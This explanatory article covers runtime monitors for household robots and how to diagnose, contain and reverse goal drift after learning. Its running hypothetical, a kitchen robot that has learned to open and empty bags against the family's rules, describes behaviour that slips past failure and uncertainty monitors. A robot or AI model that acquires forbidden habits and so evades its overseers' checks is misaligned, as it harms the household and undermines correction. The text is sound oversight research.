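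*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor developed at Siemens that uses only the task instruction and camera images. About five times a second, it estimates which phase the task is in, such as picking or placing, and the probabilities that the robot has failed or finished. It first learned from 25 hours of unlabelled robot recordings by predicting how the images would change after each command and which commands had caused a change. It then trained on a small number of episodes in which people had marked the phases, failures and completions.

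With 52 marked episodes, the monitor identified the phase correctly 93.1% of the time, but it was weak at detecting failures. Its average precision for failures was 45.9%, where 100% means it ranked every failure above everything else. With 100 episodes, average precision rose to 72.0%.

Ajith and colleagues also used the monitor to trigger recovery movements. In 40 trials with two physical arms packing reels, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. In 40 simulated trials of sorting tools, the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures. It triggered no unnecessary recoveries in any of the 80 trials, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7% per trial.

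RoboMonitor detects failed tasks but was not designed to detect changed goals. If the kitchen robot cleared the worktop by emptying a bag into the fridge, the monitor would probably classify the task as complete, unless its training episodes included opened bags marked as failures. The monitor is separate from the policy, so further training of the policy doesn't change the monitor's weights, which is an advantage for a robot that keeps learning.

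In November 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Munich presented a robot that stops and waits for help when it is unsure what to do. According to idw's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), a person then guides the robot through the unfamiliar movement, and the researchers retrain it on the situations where it was uncertain. They say this reduces the training needed by up to 20%.

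The group had described a way to measure such uncertainty in June. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two copies of a policy on the same data in different orders. Each copy generates a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them step by step. The uncertainty is the average disagreement between their adjustments:

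u(o) = average over s of [s/(1 − s)] · ‖v₁(xₛ, o) − v₂(xₛ, o)‖²

Here o is the observation, xₛ is the unfinished movement, v₁ and v₂ are the two copies' adjustments, and s runs from 0 at the start towards 1 at the end. The copies tend to agree in situations that the training data covered well. The researchers needed only 10 successful runs per task on the physical arm, and no failed runs, to set an alarm threshold.

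The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a physical arm that did tasks such as stacking bowls and putting a toy brick in a drawer, sometimes with unfamiliar objects in view. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone. It was 73% on the physical arm and 72% overall. Overall, the method left 81% of successes alone, which implies that it flagged about 63% of failures. If it wrongly flagged the other 19% of successes in a kitchen, a robot with three tasks a day would stop unnecessarily about every other day, although everyday scenes may be less confusing than the test scenes. Using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy on the physical arm from 73% to 78%, but each decision then took about two and a half times as long as without the monitor.

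The Munich method detects tasks that are likely to fail, and goal drift could make it less sensitive to the behaviour that matters. If the kitchen robot has opened hundreds of bags and trained on the results, both copies will probably produce the same action for the next bag, which is to open it. That agreement would indicate high confidence even though the family doesn't want the bag opened. Römer and colleagues did not test this case.

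Other recent monitors have the same limitation. An earlier Munich method, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), warns only if the scene is unfamiliar and the action is uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but a habit the robot has practised in its own kitchen would probably meet neither condition. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a simulated robot that consults stored demonstrations and asks for help when a learned estimate of uncertainty is high. The estimate does identify useful moments to ask, since asking equally often at random moments lowered the robot's success by 6.5 percentage points, but it too concerns failing tasks.

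*Recova* (2026), which monitors a physical robot, is easier to adapt. It sends camera images to a vision-language model with separate queries about whether the task is complete, whether the robot needs an intervention and whether the scene is back in order. A maker could add a query about each prohibition, such as whether the robot has opened a bag. These queries would check the specification itself, although the maker would have to measure how often the answers were wrong.

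Richard and colleagues describe a method that comes closer to detecting a changed goal. The maker keeps a frozen copy of the system as approved, which they call a reference twin, and regularly gives it a sample of the working system's inputs. If the twin would have lifted a bag aside but the current robot opens it, the cause is something the robot has learned since approval. They propose this for software agents. With a robot, the comparison is reliable only for the next movement, because after that the two copies would face different scenes. Like action divergence, the method also flags harmless changes.

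### Telling a changed robot from a changed home

After an alarm, the maker needs to know whether the robot changed, the home changed, or both did. Running the delivery checkpoint in today's kitchen gives part of the answer. Running the delivery and current checkpoints in both the original kitchen and today's shows how much each change contributed. The violation rates in this example are invented, and each checkpoint includes the robot's memory.

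| | Kitchen as at delivery | Kitchen today |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery checkpoint | 1% | 2% |
| Current checkpoint | 4% | 5% |

The violation rate has risen by four points. Replacing the delivery checkpoint with the current one adds three points in either kitchen, so learning accounts for three of the four. Moving either checkpoint to today's kitchen adds one point, so the change in environment accounts for the other.

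The two effects do not always simply add together, because the effect of learning can depend on the kitchen. Suppose the current checkpoint had a rate of 1% in the old kitchen and still 5% in today's. Learning would then add nothing in the old kitchen and three percentage points in today's. This could happen if the robot had learned to open a type of bag that the family never used to buy. The maker could remove those three points by restoring the old checkpoint or by keeping the bags away, but only restoring the checkpoint would remove what the robot has learned.

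To recreate the old kitchen, the maker needs photographs and a list of objects from the time of delivery, or a test kitchen set up the same way. The maker also has to keep the mix of tasks realistic. If the only change in the home is that more bags are lying around, tests that use only temptations will miss it.

The maker next separates the effects of memory and weights by keeping the current weights, clearing everything the robot has stored since delivery and repeating the tests in today's kitchen. If the rate drops from 5% to 3%, stored experience accounts for two of the three points due to learning, and the weights account for the remaining one. If it stays at 5%, clearing the memory will not solve the problem. The reverse test, with the delivery weights and the current memory, shows whether the stored lessons are harmful by themselves or only together with the new weights.

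If the memory is responsible, the maker can then delete suspect lessons one at a time. Richard and colleagues also recommend recording every external input so that an investigator can replay a run exactly, though a replay reproduces only the recorded conditions. For the kitchen robot, the most useful recording would probably cover the few seconds before it first reached for a bag, when the current and earlier versions still had the same view.

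### Responding to confirmed drift

Diagnosis may take days, so the maker should make the robot safe before the cause is certain. A sensible order is:

1. **Stop learning.** The engineer freezes the weights, the memory and the list of goals, and saves a complete copy of the robot's current state for the investigation. In a fleet, the engineer also keeps this robot's recent attempts out of the shared training data.
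2. **Restrict tasks.** The robot may still load the dishwasher but stays away from worktops with bags on them, and it stops practising in its spare time. If the drift could injure someone, it stops work altogether.
3. **Restore a checkpoint.** The engineer loads the last approved state, or only the part that the diagnosis found responsible.
4. **Re-test.** The restored robot takes the original tests in the home as it is now, and gets its full range of tasks back only if it passes.
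5. **Decide whether the specification should change instead.** The family may prefer what the robot had learned to do.

Restoring a checkpoint is usually safer than training the habit away, because further training may only suppress it. But restoring a checkpoint does not undo every change. In the example, the delivery checkpoint has a violation rate of 2% in today's kitchen, double its original rate. That is within the 3% limit, but reducing it further would require new training or a change to the home.

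Restoring a checkpoint also erases the useful things the robot has learned since it was saved. If the last approved state is four months old, the robot may forget how to use the new dishwasher rack or which cup belongs to the youngest child. Losing a rule that the family added in that time would be more serious. If they told the robot two months ago to keep out of the bedroom, and it stored this only in its memory, restoring the checkpoint erases that rule. The maker should therefore keep the family's rules outside the learned state and apply the current version after every restoration.

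Storing each skill separately can reduce these losses. In *CLARE*, Römer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) freeze the original model and add a small module, called an adapter, when the robot learns a new task. Another component chooses which adapters to use based on what the robot currently observes. On five tasks with a physical arm, performance on earlier tasks improved by an average of 2.9 percentage points during later training, whereas it fell by 17.1 points with a method that replayed old data.

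The researchers developed these adapters to prevent forgetting, but a maker might also use them to undo one thing the robot has learned and keep the rest. This would need testing. Several tasks can share an adapter, and if the maker removes one, the robot will use another in its place. If the robot learned to open bags while it was getting better at clearing worktops, the same adapter may hold both the habit and the improvement.

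Restoring one robot also does not correct anything that has already spread. Richard and colleagues note that when information is corrected, software agents often fail to update every copy and summary of it. A household robot might have shared its lesson about bags with other robots, or combined it with other lessons into a general rule. The update log should therefore record which entries and releases came from which earlier ones. The original cause may also remain. If the training data still counts an emptied bag as a success, the restored robot could relearn the habit as soon as learning resumes.

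The family and the maker share the final decision. The family may have discovered that they like having their groceries unpacked. If so, the engineer can reload the saved copy, but only after the family has agreed on the limits of the new permission. For example, the robot might unpack groceries but leave handbags, guests' bags and the child's allergy-safe food alone. The maker then updates the specification and tests the robot against it.

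A specification can drift gradually, as software versions can. If a family approves a small exception every few months, each one may seem reasonable compared with the last, even though the family would have refused the full set at delivery. Anyone who proposes a change should show the family the original specification next to the proposed one.
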